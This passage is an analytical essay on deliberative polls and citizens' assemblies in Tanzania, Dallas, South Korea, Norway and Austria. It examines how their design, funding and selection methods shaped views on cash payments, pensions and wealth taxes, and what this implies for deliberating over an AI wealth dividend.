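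Such comparisons cover only what the questionnaire measures. Someone willing to fly to Dallas for a weekend of debate may be easier to persuade than someone who would rather not, and a first questionnaire is unlikely to detect that. This was a much smaller problem in Tanzania, where 92% of those invited came.

Without a control group, organisers can report what participants think after hearing the arguments, but they can't tell how much the event changed their views. This matters most when the subject is in the news, as South Korean pensions were in 2024.

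### Basic income and child bonds in Dallas

NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited the Dallas voters from its national panel. Helena, a non-partisan organisation, ran the event with a production company and the Stanford centre. The organisers took most of the five subjects from an earlier survey of what people wanted presidential candidates to discuss. They took the 47 proposals from candidates and other policymakers. Experts from both parties checked the briefing book. Participants talked in groups of about 13 and rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

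The table shows the share of participants who supported five of the economic proposals.

| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | 17% | 10% |
| A government bond for every newborn child | 43% | 13% |
| A federal minimum wage of $15 an hour | 54% | 39% |
| Free public college for students who could not otherwise afford it | 47% | 43% |
| Earned Income Tax Credit for more middle-class workers | 73% | 81% |

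Support for basic income, already low, fell by seven points, or about 37 people. The child bond, which would have grown in value until the child turned 18 and could spend it on education or another start in life, lost more support. Among Democrats, support for it fell from 62% to 21%. Fishkin and colleagues report that Democrats worried about the cost of some proposals, given the national debt.

In Tanzania a similar idea, a savings account for every child, stayed popular after deliberation. Tanzanians would have paid for the accounts out of new gas revenue, whereas Americans would have had to find the money in a budget already in deficit. An AI fund would also have its own source of money, so the objection about debt would carry less weight against a dividend from it.

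The only proposal in the table that gained support involves the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the earnings of low-paid workers and gives nothing to people without earnings. This fits the surveys in which Americans preferred a guaranteed job to a guaranteed income. But the Dallas participants chose when unemployment was low. If AI removed large numbers of jobs, a wage top-up would not reach the people who had lost most, and experts at a new event would presumably point that out.

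Participants did not turn against taxing the rich or companies. Democrats' average rating of a wealth tax fell from 8.2 to 7.3, still high, and Republicans' stayed close to 3.9. Average support for taxing capital gains like wages hardly changed in either party. Republicans mildly favoured cutting the corporate tax rate from 21% to 15% before deliberating (5.8) but opposed it afterwards (3.5). The questionnaire listed taxes and spending as separate proposals, so participants did not say whether they would support a child bond funded by a tax on companies, the combination closest to an AI dividend.

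The event also gave each proposal little time. If the economy topic had one 90-minute group discussion and one 90-minute session with experts, its nine proposals had about 20 minutes each. That may be enough to learn that a plan is expensive but not how governments could pay for it. The Tanzanians spent two days on gas alone.

Participants filled in the final questionnaire just before they left. Fishkin and colleagues note that later surveys found some effects had faded, but participants' voting intentions still differed sharply from the control group's more than a year later. No legislature had commissioned the event, so none had to respond to it.

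### Basic income in Gyeonggi

South Korea has tied public deliberation more closely to government. Gyeonggi, the province surrounding Seoul, held a deliberation on basic income in 2020. Han and Oh (2025), in *Determinants of Preferences for Pension Reform Objectives*, cite a study by Choi and Eun which found that material self-interest had less influence on people's support for basic income after the deliberation. This finding concerns who supported the policy, not whether total support rose or fell.

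Basic income was already more popular in Gyeonggi than elsewhere. Kang's *Basic Income Debate Tightens* reports a June 2020 poll in which 57.0% of people in Gyeonggi and neighbouring Incheon were in favour and 35.8% against, compared with 48.6% and 42.8% nationwide.

The provincial government was an advocate too. Asia Economy's *Gyeonggi Province Spokesperson "Welcomes the Proposal of the National Assembly's Basic Income"* reports that the province's spokesperson welcomed a National Assembly bill proposing a nationwide deliberation on basic income. The spokesperson argued that new technology was reducing both the number of jobs and the value of labour, which is close to the argument for an AI dividend. A host that has already made up its mind is a poor judge of whether a briefing is balanced, and the same would be true of a government that announced an AI fund and then asked citizens whether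 they wanted one.

### Pensions in South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly commissioned the country's 2024 deliberation on pensions. Contributions to the national pension were 9% of earnings, and the replacement rate, the pension as a share of a worker's average earnings, was 40%. The fund was likely to run out in about 2055.

An Assembly committee chose seven subjects from the work of its expert advisers. A workshop of 34 people representing workers, employers, young people, pensioners and people insured outside a workplace then wrote the options. According to Asia Economy's *7 Public Agenda Items Derived Through a 2-Night 3-Day Workshop*, they narrowed the main question to two options. One would raise contributions to 13% and the replacement rate to 50%. The other would raise contributions to 12% and keep the replacement rate at 40%.

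The organisers telephoned 10,063 people and selected 550 of them to match the population by sex, age, region and opinion on pension reform. Matching on opinion keeps supporters of one side from being overrepresented. The members studied a booklet and videos at home for three weeks, then held discussions and questioned experts in four sessions. Asia Economy's *56% of Citizen Delegates Support Income Guarantee* (2024) gives the results of all three surveys. The last row of the table contains everyone who chose neither plan.

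| Choice | Before (late March) | After home study (13 April) | After the discussions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 13%, receive 50% | 36.9% | 50.8% | 56.0% |
| Pay 12%, receive 40% | 44.8% | 38.8% | 42.6% |
| Neither | 18.3% | 10.4% | 1.4% |

Opinion seems to have shifted toward the more generous plan during home study, before the members met, although the headline was that deliberation had turned a minority for that plan into a majority. Among members who chose one of the two plans, 45% preferred the generous one in March, 57% after home study and 57% after the discussions. The discussions helped undecided members choose, and they split between the plans in about the same proportions as everyone else.

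In Tanzania, a video about the gas did not change opinions on average, so three weeks of reading may have more effect than a thirty-minute video. But South Korea also held a general election on 10 April, between the first two surveys, and the opposition, which supported the more generous plan, won easily. The pension organisers had no control group, so it is impossible to tell whether the booklet or the campaign moved opinion. They could have found out cheaply by calling back a thousand of the 9,500 people who had answered the first telephone survey and not joined the panel.

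Han and Oh analysed the 438 members with the necessary data and report that the average score on a ten-question knowledge test rose from 4.1 to 7.6. Most of this gain probably came from the materials and discussions, since a general election is unlikely to have taught people how the state calculates a pension.

Another subject, South Korea's basic pension, was closer to a dividend. It is a non-contributory cash payment to the 70% of older people with the lowest incomes. Members chose between keeping that coverage while trying to raise the payment, and gradually narrowing it so that the poorest could receive more. In Han and Oh's sample, support for keeping the coverage rose from 41% to 52% and support for narrowing it rose from 36% to 46%. Both rose because fewer people were undecided. Among those with an answer to both this and the main question, 53% favoured keeping the coverage both before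 and after the deliberation.

### Interests and ideology

Han and Oh also asked whether people moved beyond their own interests, by looking at which members chose the more generous option on both pensions. Before the deliberation, the odds that a woman did so were about half those of a comparable man, and the odds for the self-employed were about a third of those for people in regular jobs. Afterwards, both differences were small enough to be due to chance. Political ideology mattered more after the deliberation, when each step towards the progressive end of a five-point scale multiplied the odds of choosing the generous options by 1.6. If a moderate had a 37% chance of choosing them, someone one step more progressive had a 49% chance, and someone one step more conservative had a 27% chance.

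Han and Oh conclude that deliberation took people beyond self-interest but polarised them. The evidence for polarisation is stronger. By a rough calculation that treats the two surveys as separate samples, chance could easily explain the decline in the effect of gender, but it would produce a rise this large in the effect of ideology only about one time in twenty. Also, 22% of members were undecided on at least one question before the deliberation, and the analysis counts them as not choosing the generous options. If women were undecided more often than men, the two groups would seem to have different preferences when many women had not yet formed any.

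In Dallas the parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 divisive proposals. This can be reconciled with the Korean result. Americans arrived with firm party positions on well-known disputes, and many heard the other side's best arguments for the first time. Many Koreans had no opinion on a technical choice when they arrived and may have discovered which plan suited their values. Few people have a settled view of an AI fund, so it is more like the Korean case. An American deliberation might therefore make opinion on the fund more partisan and reduce the rare agreement between Trump and Harris voters on taxing AI companies.

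### What the briefing left out and what the Assembly did

Scholars who wanted a sounder pension fund complained that the briefing presented the two plans' long-run deficits as expert opinion instead of information. The fund would have run out in 2061 under the generous plan and in 2062 under the other, so the plans looked alike on the date that people hear about most. But by 2093, according to National Assembly Budget Office estimates reported by Asia Economy, the generous plan would add 702 trillion won to the accumulated deficit and the other would cut it by 1,970 trillion. A member of the organising committee replied that the materials did include the relevant annual figures. Two payout rates for an AI fund could also look equally safe for decades, so a briefing would need to show what happens after the money runs out.

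Critics also thought the panel had too few young people, who will pay for the deficits. In Han and Oh's sample, 11% were under 30 and 32% were 60 or over. But age did not clearly predict people's choices once the analysis controlled for their other characteristics, so a younger panel might well have reached the same result. People under 18 had no seats, and an Asia Economy opinion column, *Securing Representation for the Unrepresented 'Future Generations'*, proposed adding an ombudsman to speak for them.

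The Assembly had no duty to follow the panel. Asia Economy reported that Yoo Kyung-joon, the ruling party's chief negotiator, called the panel's choice a deterioration. The Assembly's term ended in May 2024 without a reform. In September the government announced its own plan, which would raise contributions to 13%, the rate the panel had chosen (Son 2024, *Yoon administration proposes 1st hike in pension charges in 27 years*). The law that a new Assembly passed in March 2025 adopted that rate in steps, but *Reforming Korea's national pension system* puts the new replacement rate at only 43%.

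For someone with a full contribution record and average earnings of 3 million won a month, the panel's plan meant a pension of 1.5 million won a month, while the law gives 1.29 million for the same contribution. Politicians adopted the panel's full contribution increase but only three tenths of its benefit increase. Panel members could not give their view of that compromise because it was not one of their two options. Similarly, if a panel on AI wealth could choose only between a 50% stake and a 2% stake, a government could settle on 5%, which the panel had not been asked about, and call it a compromise with the public.

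A panel without a legislature's backing can have even less effect. Japan held a deliberative poll on pensions in 2011. Kim (2024), in *Pensions reform and deliberative polling*, finds that deliberation can improve people's understanding of pensions and encourage them to consider conflicting issues from a broader perspective. But academics ran the poll purely for research, and its results neither reached the wider public nor influenced policy.

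### Who sets the questions on AI

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, has run deliberative polls on AI itself. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The national control group had 273 people and the Colorado control group had 67.

These groups are small. If support for a rule were around 50%, the national participants and their control group would have to differ by about 9 percentage points before the gap was unlikely to be chance, and the two Colorado groups by about 18. Comparing each person's answers before and after makes the test more sensitive, but only large effects would be detectable in the Colorado sample.

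The organisers took the agenda from the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which regulates algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a home. Participants discussed AI in the workplace, health care and housing, the rights of consumers, and the legal duties of companies that develop or use these systems. They did not discuss who should receive the profits from AI, and the act does not cover generative AI, which has driven most of the recent rise in share prices. The lab's summary does not identify a funder, but because the agenda came from a published law, anyone can at least compare the questions with the text to see whether the organisers left out something awkward.

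Companies have played a larger part in the lab's forums on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes an Industry-Wide Forum in November 2025 with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The forum brought together 503 people from the United States and India on an online platform with AI-assisted moderation. The lab presents the companies as partners but does not specify who paid for what.

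Participants were happy to use agents for low-risk tasks and cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or asked for approval before completing an action. They also preferred an agent that asks about a user's cultural norms to one that guesses.

A company can build each of these conclusions into a product. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, responded that the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which are security, privacy and safeguards. Companies can easily act on such conclusions because the public has asked for something they were already selling. They would have less reason to support a forum on sharing profits. Microsoft, for example, would almost certainly come under Sanders's bill, and it would be strange for the company to help pay for a forum that might recommend handing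 over half its shares.

As a safeguard, academics in India and outside organisations, including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, checked the forum's briefing materials for balance. Some of these reviewers also answered participants' questions as experts, so they helped shape the event they were judging. Reviewers can correct a slanted paragraph about AI agents, but the forum's subject had already ruled out the distribution of wealth. An independent funder and a published list of the questions organisers considered and rejected would help address this restriction.

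The lab planned a second industry forum on AI agents for 2026, with more companies and a wider scope. No organiser appears to have published a deliberative poll on who should receive the wealth that AI produces. The nearest evidence is what people in Tanzania, Dallas and South Korea thought about money from other sources.

### When cash loses support

Support for unconditional payments fell in Tanzania and Dallas, the two events with a control group. In South Korea, support for the wide basic pension held steady and support for the more generous national pension rose. The Korean exercise had no control group, so the rise is weaker evidence than the falls in Tanzania and Dallas. Still, the difference between these cases probably has more to do with what the organisers offered than with national character.

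In Tanzania, cash competed with public services that many people lacked. In Dallas, basic income was offered alongside a wage top-up that was cheaper and went to people with jobs. Of the three, only the Korean question offered people more cash at a low price. For one extra point of contributions, members could have ten extra points of pension, and the cost to later generations was easy to miss.

Existing benefits also have an advantage over new ones. Korean members who chose the wide basic pension were defending a payment that older people already received, whereas the American and Tanzanian participants were considering payments that nobody had received yet. An AI dividend would be unfamiliar at first and might lose support in its first deliberation, but it might become hard to take away once people had received it for a few years.

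The falls may also have a simpler explanation. Proposals that sound attractive in one line may lose support whenever someone explains costs that few people had thought about. This would account for the falls in support for the child bond, the $15 minimum wage and the cut in corporate tax, which have little else in common. If so, support for the compulsory transfer of shares, which 69% of Americans backed in Verasight's survey, could also fall, because the question mentioned no costs. A dividend of a stated size, from a stated source, would probably lose less support.

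A deliberative poll on AI could test these explanations by varying the alternative to a dividend. All participants would hear about the same dividend, but a randomly chosen third would compare it with better public services, another third with a wage top-up and the rest with leaving the money to the companies' shareholders. I would guess that the dividend would get the least support against services and the most against shareholders. If so, the choice of comparison would determine much of the result.

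## Citizens' assemblies on wealth and on AI

Members of a citizens' assembly, unlike participants in a deliberative poll, write their own proposals, so someone who dislikes both a 2% and a 50% stake in AI companies can argue for 10%. In 2024 and 2025, assemblies in Norway, Austria and Germany wrote proposals on wealth, and one in French-speaking Switzerland wrote proposals on AI. How well their proposals reflect the wider public depends first on how the organisers chose the members.

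### From ten thousand letters to fifty seats

Organisers choose an assembly's members through two lotteries, one to decide whom to invite and one to pick from those who volunteer. Quotas in the second lottery keep the group's makeup close to the population's, but who volunteers still affects the result.

Suppose an assembly has 50 seats and the organisers send 10,000 letters in a country where 30% of adults have a degree. About 3,000 letters reach graduates and 7,000 reach other people. If 10% of the graduates volunteer but only 3% of the others, the organisers have 300 graduates and 210 non-graduates to choose from. A simple random draw would give graduates about 29 of the 50 seats. Quotas limit them to 15, so a graduate who volunteers has a 5% chance of a seat and a non-graduate has a 17% chance. This makes up for the difference in volunteering rates, and one in 200 of the people who received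 a letter ends up in the assembly in both groups.

Quotas on several characteristics at once can accidentally exclude some volunteers. Suppose half the members must also be under 45. Organisers could fill all 15 graduate seats with younger people and still meet every quota, but older graduates would then have no chance of a seat. Selection algorithms prevent this. They search through the combinations of members that satisfy all the quotas, then find the lottery among those combinations that gives the volunteer least likely to be chosen the highest possible chance. The table shows the result for one possible set of volunteers.

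| Volunteers | Number | Seats | Chance of a seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates under 45 | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Graduates aged 45 or over | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Non-graduates under 45 | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Non-graduates aged 45 or over | 190 | 20 | 11% |

Moving a seat from one group of graduates to the other would push someone's chance of selection below 5%, so the algorithm can't do better for the graduates. It can't make everyone's chances equal because only 20 younger people without a degree volunteered, and the quotas require at least 10 of them. If those 20 are unusual for their age group, the assembly won't represent that group well.

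Quotas also don't correct for characteristics that organisers don't measure. Suppose half the population wants an AI dividend, and supporters are twice as likely to volunteer as opponents at every age and level of education. Two thirds of the volunteers will be supporters, however many letters the organisers send, and so will about 33 of the 50 members, even though the assembly matches the census exactly.

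Norway's Future Panel, which met from January to April 2025, shows how large these differences can be. The organisers invited 40,000 people and 3,785 (9.5%) volunteered, according to Future Assembly's *The Citizens Assembly for Norways Future* (2025), the report that the members wrote with their secretariat. Hugh Pope, an adviser to DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, says this is about twice the usual rate. Half of the invitations went through the government's secure digital post and half by text message, according to Pope's *Norway's citizens want to share their fortune with future generations and the world* (2025). Since 64% of the volunteers were invited by digital post, about 12% of the people invited that way must have volunteered, compared with 7% of those who received a text.

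For *Guter Rat für Rückverteilung*, an evaluation of an Austrian assembly, Haselmayer and Schindler (2024) interviewed ten members, four of whom had at first suspected that the invitation was a scam. An invitation through an official channel might have reassured people.

Three quarters of the Norwegian volunteers had been in higher education, but the second lottery reduced their share to just over a third of the 66 members. By a rough calculation, a volunteer with higher education had a 0.8% chance of a seat, compared with more than 4% for everyone else. The organisers also gave 19 seats to people aged 16 to 24, so that they could speak for children under 16 as well as for themselves. This is one way to represent people who will be affected by a fund for longest but cannot vote.

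The other quotas were for sex, region and vote in the 2021 election. Reuters, in *How should Norway spend its cash?*, also mentions attitudes to climate change, but the official list does not include them. Income and wealth are not on the list either, although the panel's subject was money. The organisers also did not match members to the public by their opinion of the oil fund, whereas the South Korean organisers had matched theirs by opinion on pension reform.

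Ten of the 66 members dropped out after the first session, which was online. Most left because of work or illness, and nobody left after the members had met in person. The published breakdown describes all 66, so the 56 who finished may have matched the population less well.

Payment can bring in people who would otherwise stay away. The Austrian assembly paid members €1,200 a weekend, or €7,200 for all six, while Austria's national climate assembly had paid €100 a weekend. In Haselmayer and Schindler's first survey, 43% of members called the payment important to their decision to take part. Members with low incomes or little schooling said so somewhat more often, but the differences were small and could be due to chance.

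High pay also gives people a reason to lie about themselves. In the made-up example, a younger graduate who hid their degree would raise their chance of a seat from 5% to about 70%. Haselmayer and Schindler think this probably didn't happen in Austria, because applicants would have needed to know which answers the organisers were short of. Lying in this way would be easier if organisers announced their quotas before registration closed.

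### What Norwegians wanted from their oil fund

Seven Norwegian organisations commissioned the Future Panel to get citizens' advice on the country's oil fund, which was then worth $1.8 trillion, or $326,000 per resident. The organisations were Save the Children, Norwegian Church Aid, Caritas, WWF, the Norwegian Children and Youth Council, the environmental group Framtiden i våre hender (Future in Our Hands) and Langsikt, a think tank for long-term policy. The government can spend about 3% of the fund's value each year, or nearly $10,000 per resident. This money goes into the state budget rather than directly to residents.

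Members were asked how Norway could use its wealth "to the benefit of the world, ourselves and future generations". They were to decide which values should guide the country, which of the world's problems Norway had particularly good reasons to help solve, and how it should use the oil fund. They met eight times, six of them online, for a total of 52.5 hours per member. Fifteen speakers, including the fund's first chief executive, a deputy governor of the central bank and a philosopher, explained how the fund works or argued about what it should do. Members wrote drafts in groups, published them for comment at an open meeting, revised them and voted anonymously.

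Nineteen proposals won more than 75% of the votes and became recommendations. Four of them concern the fund directly:

- Parliament should earmark the money that it takes from the fund for purposes such as education, health, infrastructure and research, and not for administration.
- The fund should set aside a fixed percentage for sustainable investments in developing countries, and accept higher risk and lower returns on them.
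- Parliament should write clearer rules for using the fund in wars, natural disasters and pandemics.
- The fund should move quickly towards its target of investing 2% in renewable energy. According to Reuters, it had reached 0.1%.

The other fifteen range from global health research and stronger armed forces to a commissioner who would speak for future generations.

None of the 19 would pay money directly to Norwegians, nor would any of the six proposals that won a majority but less than 75%. The members wrote that people might have to get used to living with a little less so that later generations could have more. Jonas Krogh, a 31-year-old member, told Pope that most of them had arrived expecting to decide exactly how to spend the money, for example on roads or free school lunches, and had gradually dropped the idea.

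This resembles the fall in support for cash payments in Tanzania, but the evidence is much weaker. The official report contains members' recollections of how their views changed, but no survey from before and after. Norwegians also already receive the oil money as public services, so a member who said nothing about cash may have been content with that arrangement. People in a country with a new AI fund would not already be receiving its money as public services.

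The 75% rule limited what the panel could recommend. A proposal for a "drastic" increase in spending on renewable energy won 70.2%, and passed only after members removed that word. Some members apparently did not vote on the original wording, because 70.2% matches 33 votes out of 47 but no whole number of votes out of 56. A proposal to accept a lower return on all the fund's sustainable investments, and to keep out of arms and fossil fuels, also fell short of 75%.

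A high threshold can keep an assembly from recommending incompatible ways to divide the same money. If three such proposals each won two thirds of the votes, all three would fail under a 75% rule. But the present arrangement would then continue, even though two thirds of the members preferred each proposal to it. High thresholds also favour vague wording, because most people can agree to a "specific percentage" if the proposal doesn't give the number.

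The cost of following the recommendation depends heavily on the percentage. At the end of 2025 the oil fund was worth 21,268 billion kroner. If it put 5% of that into investments that return one percentage point less a year, it would lose about 10.6 billion kroner annually, or some 1,900 kroner per resident. At 1%, it would lose a fifth as much. A finance minister who wanted to follow the recommendation would have to choose the percentage without guidance from the members. An assembly that recommended "a fair share" of AI profits would leave its government with the same problem.

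### What became of the Norwegian proposals

The government had promised nothing, but the seven commissioners had promised to reply in writing within a month, publish the recommendations unedited, present them in parliament and assess their effects after twelve months. That assessment was due in spring 2026, and the commissioners do not appear to have published it.

The first political reactions were friendly but vague. Andreas Bjelland Eriksen, the climate and environment minister, called the panel "exciting" on national television and wanted more like it, which was praise for the method rather than for any proposal. A parliamentary candidate for the small Centre Party wrote that politicians could not claim to listen to the people and then ignore them.

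On 27 March 2026 the Norwegian government sent parliament its yearly report on the fund, the Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026). In the English summary, the government says the fund is "not a policy tool" for anything except long-term saving. It says the fund should earn the highest possible return at an acceptable risk, and that politicians should pursue other aims through the budget. This is close to the opposite of what the panel recommended on developing countries, and the summary does not mention the panel.

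Parliament mostly agreed with the government. In Stortinget's *Innstilling fra finanskomiteen om Statens pensjonsfond 2026* (2026), the finance committee's report on the fund, every member except those from the Socialist Left, Red and Green parties accepted that restricting investments for non-financial reasons would worsen the balance between return and risk. The committee had invited the finance minister, the central bank governor and the managers of the state's pension funds to its public hearing. Members from those three parties and the Liberals wanted the fund to vote more often for climate action at company meetings, citing research by Framtiden i våre hender, which had helped commission the panel. At least on this point, lobbying by one of the panel's commissioners influenced parliament's text more directly than a recommendation from the panel's 56 citizens.

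The panel's proposals did not address some of the government's concerns. The fund now pays for about 27% of the state budget, so a lower return would eventually mean higher taxes or fewer services. An expert council also warned that foreign governments might see the fund as an arm of Norwegian foreign policy and retaliate. This risk would grow the more openly the fund was used to do good abroad.

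The members also asked for stricter ethical standards for the companies the fund invests in, and that question is still open. In November 2025 parliament asked the government to review the fund's ethical rules, and the government appointed a commission with a deadline of 15 October 2026. A public consultation will follow. The finance minister wanted the review to find a better balance between competing considerations, so it could loosen the standards rather than tighten them.

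Rules that stop politicians from raiding a fund also make it hard for an assembly to redirect it. Norway's parties have agreed for decades on how to run the country's oil fund, and they see that agreement as one reason for the fund's success. An assembly on an AI fund would probably have much more influence before a legislature wrote the fund's mandate than after.

The panel reached a small audience. Pope reports that the national media covered the launch and, to a lesser extent, the results, while at least seven local outlets interviewed members from their area. Knut Kjær, the fund's first chief executive, supported the panel and was disappointed by the coverage. Cathrine Skar of SoCentral, one of the two non-profits that ran the panel, told Pope that interest in most assemblies fades after the opening. Estimates of the panel's cost range from about €324,000, in *What to do with 1.7 trillion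 euros?* (2025), to Pope's €430,000. A country with a $1.8 trillion fund can easily afford either amount, but it is a lot to spend on advice that few voters hear about.

### Fifty Austrians with €25 million

Unlike the Norwegian panel, the Good Council for Redistribution, which met in Salzburg from March to June 2024, had money to give away. Marlene Engelhorn, a descendant of the founder of the chemical company BASF, inherited a fortune from her grandmother and decided to give most of it away. She co-founded Taxmenow, an initiative for higher taxes on the rich. Before the council met, she moved €25 million to a trust account, and the council's 50 members, chosen by lottery, decided who would receive it.

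The council could not fund profit-making projects, political parties, or anything unconstitutional, hostile to life or inhumane. On the first two weekends the members mainly heard lectures on the distribution of wealth. Later they split into groups by subject and looked for projects to support.

AFP's *Austrian heiress' 25 million euro giveaway finalized* reported that the money would go to 77 groups working on subjects such as the environment, education and affordable housing. Fundraising-Magazin's *Macht was draus!* (2024) counts 80 projects, perhaps because some groups had more than one. Kontrast.at (2024) lists recipients including women's refuges, an association for deaf people and a body that represents live-in carers. It adds that a sizeable part went to organisations that campaign for fairer taxes, such as Attac Austria and the Momentum Institute.

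The grants run over several years. They range from €40,000 to €1.6 million, according to EMEA Tribune's *Austrian group finalises 25 million euro giveaway of heiress's money*, and average €325,000. The conservation group Naturschutzbund, which buys and leases land to protect wildlife, will receive support for four years.

The council could have handed out cash, but an equal share for everyone in Austria would have been less than €3. Its decision to fund organisations therefore provides little evidence about how citizens would divide a sum large enough to change people's lives. It is better evidence on whether ordinary people can share out real money without falling out or letting a few members control the decision.

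Haselmayer and Schindler's second survey was completed by 39 of the council's 50 members. Of these, 95% thought the council was a good or very good thing and 97% thought the facilitators were fair. About one in ten thought facilitators had at least partly tried to influence discussions with their own opinions, and about a fifth thought some members had too much influence.

Interviews with ten members, held while the council was still meeting, show more conflict. One woman said the mood got rougher as the decisions about money came closer. She thought members who wanted to push through their own projects listened less, and some offered to support another member's proposal in return for support for theirs. Two others described a dispute over a project that two members of their group were determined to fund and the rest opposed or doubted. The facilitator had the group talk first about how they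 felt, then about the facts, and they settled on a much smaller grant.

The theory of dividing money predicts vote trading. It isn't always harmful, since a member who cares deeply about housing and a little about conservation can gain by trading with someone who has the opposite priorities. But people outside the trade lose by it. With 77 winners and €25 million of someone else's money, hardly anyone had to lose. Bargaining would probably be harder in an assembly on AI wealth, because a larger payment to displaced workers would mean a smaller dividend for everyone else.

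The surveys also covered members' views on taxing wealth. Among the 35 who answered in both rounds, 97% already favoured some kind of wealth tax before the first weekend, so support had little room to grow. But the share who wanted to exempt fortunes below €1 million rose from 51% to 86%. For inheritance tax, which Austria does not have, the share who chose that threshold rose from 50% to 74%. The share who thought the richest 1% should own much less of the country's wealth rose from 68% to 90%.

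Neither the interviews nor questions to the organisers and experts revealed why members settled on €1 million, although some had started with a higher figure and some with a lower one. The evaluators suspect that the number caught on informally. In Tanzania the researchers found no sign that participants drifted towards their group's views, but those participants spent only two days together, while the Austrians spent six weekends. An assembly on an AI fund might likewise settle on 5% or 10% because it is a round number that others have mentioned.

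One interviewed member had been glad that Austria had abolished its inheritance tax, because she thought it would take most of a €100,000 legacy. After learning that such taxes usually start at a much higher amount, she supported one. Her case suggests that some people oppose taxes on wealth because of a mistake that a briefing can correct. The evaluation can't show how common this was, because it had no control group and almost everyone supported the tax from the start. The council paid for the evaluation. Nine members answered the first survey but not the second. Seven of them were men, and nearly all were interested in politics, compared with about half of the others.

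Press coverage focused more on the heiress, Engelhorn, than on the council. *Über Reichtum berichten* (Theine, Verita and Gartiser, 2025) compared 162 items about the council, published in 26 German-language news outlets from January to October 2024, with the council's own publications. The idea that decisions about redistribution need democratic participation accounted for 40% of the arguments in the council's publications but 26% of those in the media. Around a quarter of the coverage questioned the council or defended the existing distribution of wealth.

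Theine and colleagues regret that journalists neglected the structural criticism of wealth, but a reader who disagrees with that criticism may think it normal for a quarter of the coverage of a contested subject to be critical. The focus on the donor is a more general problem. Engelhorn's wealth and her decision to give it up made the council newsworthy but also drew attention away from what the 50 members thought. If an AI company gave an assembly some of its shares to distribute, its chief executive would probably attract more coverage than the assembly.

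### Commissioners with a view

In both countries, the assembly's funders had strong opinions on its subject. The Norwegian commissioners work on foreign aid, children, nature and the long term, and the panel recommended more attention to all four. A critic could argue that they bought support for what they already wanted.

Parts of the Norwegian remit support the criticism. The second question was which problems Norway should help to solve, which left out whether it should help at all. None of the questions covered whether residents should receive more of the money themselves or pay lower taxes. Members could have raised these options, but most people answer the question they are given. When the panel opened, Langsikt's chief executive, Eirik Mofoss, hoped for a national debate about how Norway could contribute to a better future given common global challenges, a much narrower topic than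 what to do with the fund. Ohren, who sat on one of the panel's advisory boards, records in *The Norwegian Future Panel* (2026) that participants did not shape the agenda.

The choice of witnesses is harder to judge. The official report says the commissioners had no influence on the information members received. A group of six experts, mostly academics, proposed the speakers, and an 11-person board from outside the commissioning organisations checked the material for balance. But the report also lists testimony from women farmers from Zambia that came through Norwegian Church Aid, one of the commissioners. The other speakers included the deputy governor of the central bank and a project manager from Civita, a free-market think tank, so members did hear people who would defend the present rules.

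The organisers have a reasonable reply. Skar told Pope that the commissioners could give only a short presentation at the start, that nobody had accused them of planting recommendations, and that many of the results did not match their positions. Framtiden i våre hender's *Lytt til folkepanelene* (2025), which urges politicians to listen to citizens' panels, repeats that the seven organisations had no say over the process or the recommendations.

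The recommendations partly confirm this. The members asked for more spending on roads and the armed forces, and for taxes and regulations that make it easier to start a business. These are unlikely to be top priorities for an environmental or aid organisation. Keeping the fund out of arms and fossil fuels would have suited several of the commissioners, but the proposal fell short of 75% support. The panel did not simply adopt its sponsors' programme, though the remit probably made some conclusions easier to reach.

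Engelhorn campaigns for taxes on wealth, and the Austrian council gave some of her money to organisations that do the same. But 97% of members favoured a wealth tax before they had heard any expert, so the lectures can't explain the majority, even though about 40% of members would have liked to hear at least some different experts. More likely, people who dislike such taxes ignored an invitation to redistribute an heiress's fortune, or members gave the answers they thought the council wanted. Haselmayer and Schindler consider the second possibility and add that the council had already been in the news. A balanced panel of experts and quotas for age and education would not have solved either problem.

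Organisers could deal with this problem by asking one question about the subject on the registration form and setting a quota for the answers, although people who knew about the quota could claim whichever opinion was in short supply. Organisers could also let members help choose the experts, as Haselmayer and Schindler suggest.

The simplest protection for an assembly on AI wealth may be to have opponents write its remit together. An AI company would prefer a question about preparing workers for change, while a trade union would prefer one about how much the companies should pay. If both had to agree on the wording, neither could easily keep ownership or taxation off the agenda, and each could propose witnesses whom the other would leave out.

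### Assemblies on tax and on AI

Germany's 2025 citizens' debate on tax dealt with a question similar to one that an AI wealth assembly would face. Its 40 participants proposed a one-off levy on large fortunes. Sanders's tax on AI companies is also a one-off levy, paid in shares. Either levy would discourage investment if investors expected another, and a group that meets once cannot promise that future parliaments won't impose one.

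In the same year, 40 people in an assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals. Even if those 40 were a purely random sample, the margin of error on an evenly split question would be about 15 percentage points.

No citizens' assembly appears to have been asked how to divide the wealth from AI. Norway's panel may have come closest, though unintentionally, because its 56 members were deliberating about the country's oil fund, which already receives some of the gains from AI. The fund owns about 1.5% of all the listed shares in the world, according to *What to do with 1.7 trillion euros?*, and the minority on parliament's finance committee worried that ten large technology companies account for much of its income. If the fund holds 1.5% of an AI company worth $3 trillion, that stake is worth $45 billion, or about $8,200 for each Norwegian. Spending 3% of it a year would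 pay for about $245 of public services per person.

Their recommendation on AI does not address this. In it, members asked the government to follow the European Union's AI Act, prevent the spread of fake news and propaganda, and use AI to simplify bureaucracy and adapt teaching to each pupil. They treated AI as a technology to regulate and the fund as a pool of oil money, although the fund's money increasingly comes from AI. An assembly with a general remit on AI might also treat the two separately unless somebody put the ownership of AI companies on the agenda.

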